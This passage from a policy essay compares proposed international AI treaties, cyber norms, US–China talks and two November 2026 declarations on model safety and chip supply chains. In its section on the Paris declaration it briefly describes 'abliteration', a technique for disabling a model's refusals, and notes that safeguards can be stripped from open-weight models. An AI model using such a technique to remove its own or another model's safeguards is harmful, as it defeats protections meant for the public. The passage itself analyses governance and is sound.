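The proposal by Scholefield and colleagues would require less of states than the two caps would. A model above a compute threshold would need audits of its abilities, the developer's security and the developer's risk management. The national institutes would then decide whether work could continue. That is more power than the OPCW has, since its inspectors can report what they find in a factory but can't close it.

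Current testing is too limited for how much would depend on the audits. Scholefield and colleagues concede that testing remains immature, and cite a warning by the UK's institute that tests can't currently certify a system as safe. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score, and testers can't imagine every way a model might do harm.

The proposals also differ on who has to prove what. One researcher, Righetti, assumes that officials will have to prove a model dangerous, and suggests designing tests that would convince a sceptical public. His example is a trial of whether people without training could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe.

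Righetti's approach may be easiest to apply to cyber ability. A trial with biological weapons would be slow, expensive and dangerous, whereas testers can let a model attack a copy of a real program and see whether it breaks in. The result convinces people who know nothing about AI. But such a test proves only that the model is dangerous if the wrong people use it, and a developer with good safeguards will answer that those people aren't among its users.

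The network's membership is another difficulty. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but none in China, whose companies make the strongest open-weight models. An order from these institutes to stop work on a Chinese model would have no force in China. If the network admitted a Chinese institute, it would have to let that institute examine American models.

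### How the drafts would have dealt with the models of 2026

This test assumes that each draft was already binding on every state on 1 January 2026. That was three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and about eight months before Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits.

Under Miotti's cap, neither company could lawfully have trained its model, since both models almost certainly needed far more than 10²⁴ operations. Companies would also have had to stop using GPT-5 and delete their copies of DeepSeek-V3.2, because his ban extends to possession and use. Criminals who had already downloaded an open model would have kept it, while law-abiding defenders such as hospitals and browser makers would no longer have had anything comparable.

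Scher and colleagues avoid this by letting people go on using existing models. Their halt would also have helped defenders. The best closed models were several months ahead of the best open ones, and if nobody could train anything stronger, that lead would have lasted until somebody stole a closed model's weights or small models trained under the cap caught up. Mozilla would still have lost the use of Mythos Preview, but potential attackers would also have had no similar model to use against Firefox.

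The same halt would achieve less if it began now. Kimi K3's weights are already public, and under the rule for existing models anyone could keep running them. Each month of delay adds to the capable models that the agreement would leave in circulation.

The conditional treaty fits the cyber problem best because it could have treated the two models differently. Auditors might have let Anthropic continue, since it kept the weights private and chose its users, and might have told Z.ai not to publish. This assumes that the auditors had power over publication as well as training, that China accepted their authority, and that they finished testing before the weights were released. Under the framework convention, the outcome would have depended entirely on whether states had finished the first protocol.

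### Calls for a treaty in the autumn of 2026

Two better-known figures took up the subject in September 2026. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that the world has governed dangers from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland. Ahmet Üzümcü led the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, including the years when it removed Syria's declared chemical weapons, so he knows better than most what inspectors can achieve when a government conceals information.

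Mary Robinson and other former leaders first asked for a new international AI safety body in May 2023, and she repeated the request in *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*. She welcomed the cooperation between the United States and China at a summit in Seoul but complained that the commitments made there were voluntary.

Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that warnings from the heads of AI companies demand urgent work on international law. Harold Koh publicly set out the American view that existing international law applies in cyberspace in 2012, when he was the US State Department's legal adviser. Martin and Kelly's proposal of November 2026 for verifiable limits and independent audits concerns the most advanced AI in general, as do the four drafts.

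### Existing rules on cyberattacks

Governments have agreed on rules for their own conduct in cyberspace, but not on rules for AI models. In 2015 experts from twenty states, including the United States, China and Russia, proposed eleven voluntary norms, and the UN General Assembly called on all members to follow them. Under these norms, states should not damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law, or knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyberattacks. They should also encourage responsible reporting of software flaws and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and techniques.

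The last of these comes close to an agreement on cyber-capable models. But a general AI model isn't a malicious tool in the ordinary sense, and under the norm, each state decides what counts as trying. A drafter could still start from it, because states have accepted the principle and would only need to agree on how it applies to model weights.

On 23 December 2015, the same day the UN General Assembly adopted its resolution on the norm against attacking infrastructure, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia had helped to write the UN norms, which no inspector or court enforced. In 2025, UN members agreed to set up a permanent forum on the subject, where they can raise complaints.

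Criminals, unlike states, face binding rules. The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires its roughly eighty parties to criminalise producing or distributing a program designed mainly for computer crime, if the person intends it for that use. It exempts authorised testing and the protection of computer systems. This provision is the closest equivalent in existing cyber law to the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion. A newer UN convention, adopted in December 2024, has a similar clause.

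Such a rule would make a gang guilty if it trained a model to break into banks, but it would not apply to Moonshot, which designed Kimi K3 as a general assistant and had no intention of helping thieves. The rule works well against people who sell criminal tools but does very little to stop the spread of powerful general models. China and Russia also have not joined the Budapest Convention.

### Washington, Beijing and central control

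The United States has already ruled out some of the proposals. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his government totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. That position excludes both an agency that sets thresholds, as Miotti proposes, and an international laboratory with a monopoly on the riskiest models.

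A bargain between governments may still be possible. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement run by an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, and each country would verify compliance for itself. An American president might find that easier to accept than a UN agency. But Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist, and that their plan would give up the American lead in AI and might expose secrets.

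The two countries at least resumed talks in May, according to Kritski and Almeida's *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (2026). Kritski and Almeida believe that both governments recognise the dangers, but that neither will slow down because each fears that restraint would help the other. The countries' most specific agreement on AI dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi said that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither side had to give up anything it wanted, and neither can check whether the other is complying.

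In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The US calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", following President Trump's order to rename AI, and China calls it the China–US AI dialogue. The arrangement requires them to talk but doesn't limit what either may build or publish.

The United Nations offers a wider forum. An opinion piece in Singapore Law Watch supports the UN's dialogue on AI, in which every country has a seat and to which a new scientific panel reports. The writer admits that UN processes are slow. A scientific panel could still be useful, because an agreement on AI will need someone to say when a threshold is out of date. The ozone treaty's parties relied on expert panels when they tightened their limits.

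### The two declarations of November 2026

On 9 November President Macron of France brought together about fifty political leaders, company heads and researchers by video. They produced a declaration on AI safety that directly addresses cyberattacks. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine signatory states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

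The United States did not sign, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, according to Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Arab48 names only six signatory states. It omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, which may have joined shortly after the first announcement. Neither list includes China or the companies Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, whose open-weight models cause much of the concern.

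The signatories promise to develop common methods for testing advanced models and to publish non-sensitive findings in a shared format. Cyberattacks are among the misuses they want to prevent. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to building ways to shut down any model within their control, including during training and internal use. Covering those stages would address cases like the Hugging Face break-in, which rules that apply only at release would miss.

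The shutdown promise can't cover models whose weights are public, and for those the companies accept a much weaker duty. They "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards, and the importance of dealing with it without losing the benefits of open development, but no company promises to withhold any weights. One removal method the declaration mentions is "abliteration", which finds and switches off the part of a model's internal activity that makes it refuse requests.

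The clauses on incidents are similarly cautious. Governments and companies recognise the value of sharing timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents, and will explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. This is far weaker than the duty to report in the convention on nuclear accidents. Governments do commit to offering whistleblowers secure channels, which could prove valuable if an agreement eventually has to rely on informers.

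Critics focused on enforcement. Global News reports that the declaration is not binding, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement sets no timetable or penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks effective enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents, but that voluntary standards had failed before and would fail again unless regulators followed up.

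He is right that nobody can enforce the declaration. It could still help prepare a stronger treaty, as the Vienna Convention did for ozone, because any later treaty will need agreed tests and shared terms for describing incidents. The obstacle is that the declaration's signatories do not include both the United States and China, whereas the Vienna Convention's included both the United States and the Soviet Union. Libnanews reports that Britain intends to put AI high on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027, and the G20 includes both the United States and China.

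Six days after the Paris meeting, the United States signed a separate declaration with nine partners: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All belong to Pax Silica, an American initiative launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips and the minerals used to make them. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* presents it as a response to competition with China.

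According to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the ten governments regard protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure as a shared task. They reaffirm the importance of cooperating to enforce their own policies on keeping these from outsiders. They also resolve to set up working groups and propose five, including one on the security and resilience of AI. The definition of sensitive technologies includes software and knowledge, which seems broad enough to cover model weights.

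A coalition of this kind could one day impose the trade restrictions that an AI agreement needs. Several members matter to the chip industry, but Taiwan, the home of TSMC, didn't sign, and neither did the Netherlands, whose company ASML builds the machines that print chips. A country could escape the ozone treaty's trade ban by accepting the treaty's limits, whereas the San Francisco text protects its members' supply chains and offers China nothing in return for restraint.

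| Initiative | Who takes part | What they have agreed to do | Main gap for a cyber agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN norms (2015) | All UN members, by a General Assembly resolution | Refrain from certain attacks and try to stop malicious tools from spreading | Voluntary, and silent on AI models |
| US–China dialogue (September 2026) | The United States and China | Hold talks and use a channel for incidents | No limits on either side |
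| Paris declaration (9 November 2026) | Nine states and nine companies | Develop common tests, disclose risks, build shutdown mechanisms and share information | No penalties, and neither the US nor China |
| San Francisco Declaration (15 November 2026) | Ten states led by the US | Protect technology and infrastructure, and set up working groups | Concerned with supply chains, and China is outside |

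Only Japan and the United Kingdom appear on both November lists, so the states and companies that discuss testing models are mostly different from the states organising the supply of chips. An agreement that offered access to chips in return for accepting tests would have to bring the two groups together.

### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. Kritski and Almeida agree that fear has often preceded international controls, and cite public support for nuclear arms control and the 1972 ban on biological weapons.

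The history of the two older treaties partly supports these proposals. The ozone hole and Iraq's gas attacks made the negotiations urgent, but diplomats had started both earlier. States signed the Vienna Convention two months before the ozone hole was reported, and negotiators in Geneva had been working on a chemical weapons treaty for years before Iraq's gas attack on Halabja. The shocks helped because a text, or at least a forum, already existed.

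It is also unclear how large a shock would be needed. Four months after the Hugging Face break-in, governments had produced a voluntary declaration and some working groups. Scher and colleagues sensibly want a text ready for when leaders are willing to act. But these drafts were written mainly to prevent superintelligence, so if the crisis is a wave of cyberattacks, governments that use one would still have to write the rules on publishing weights and giving defenders access.
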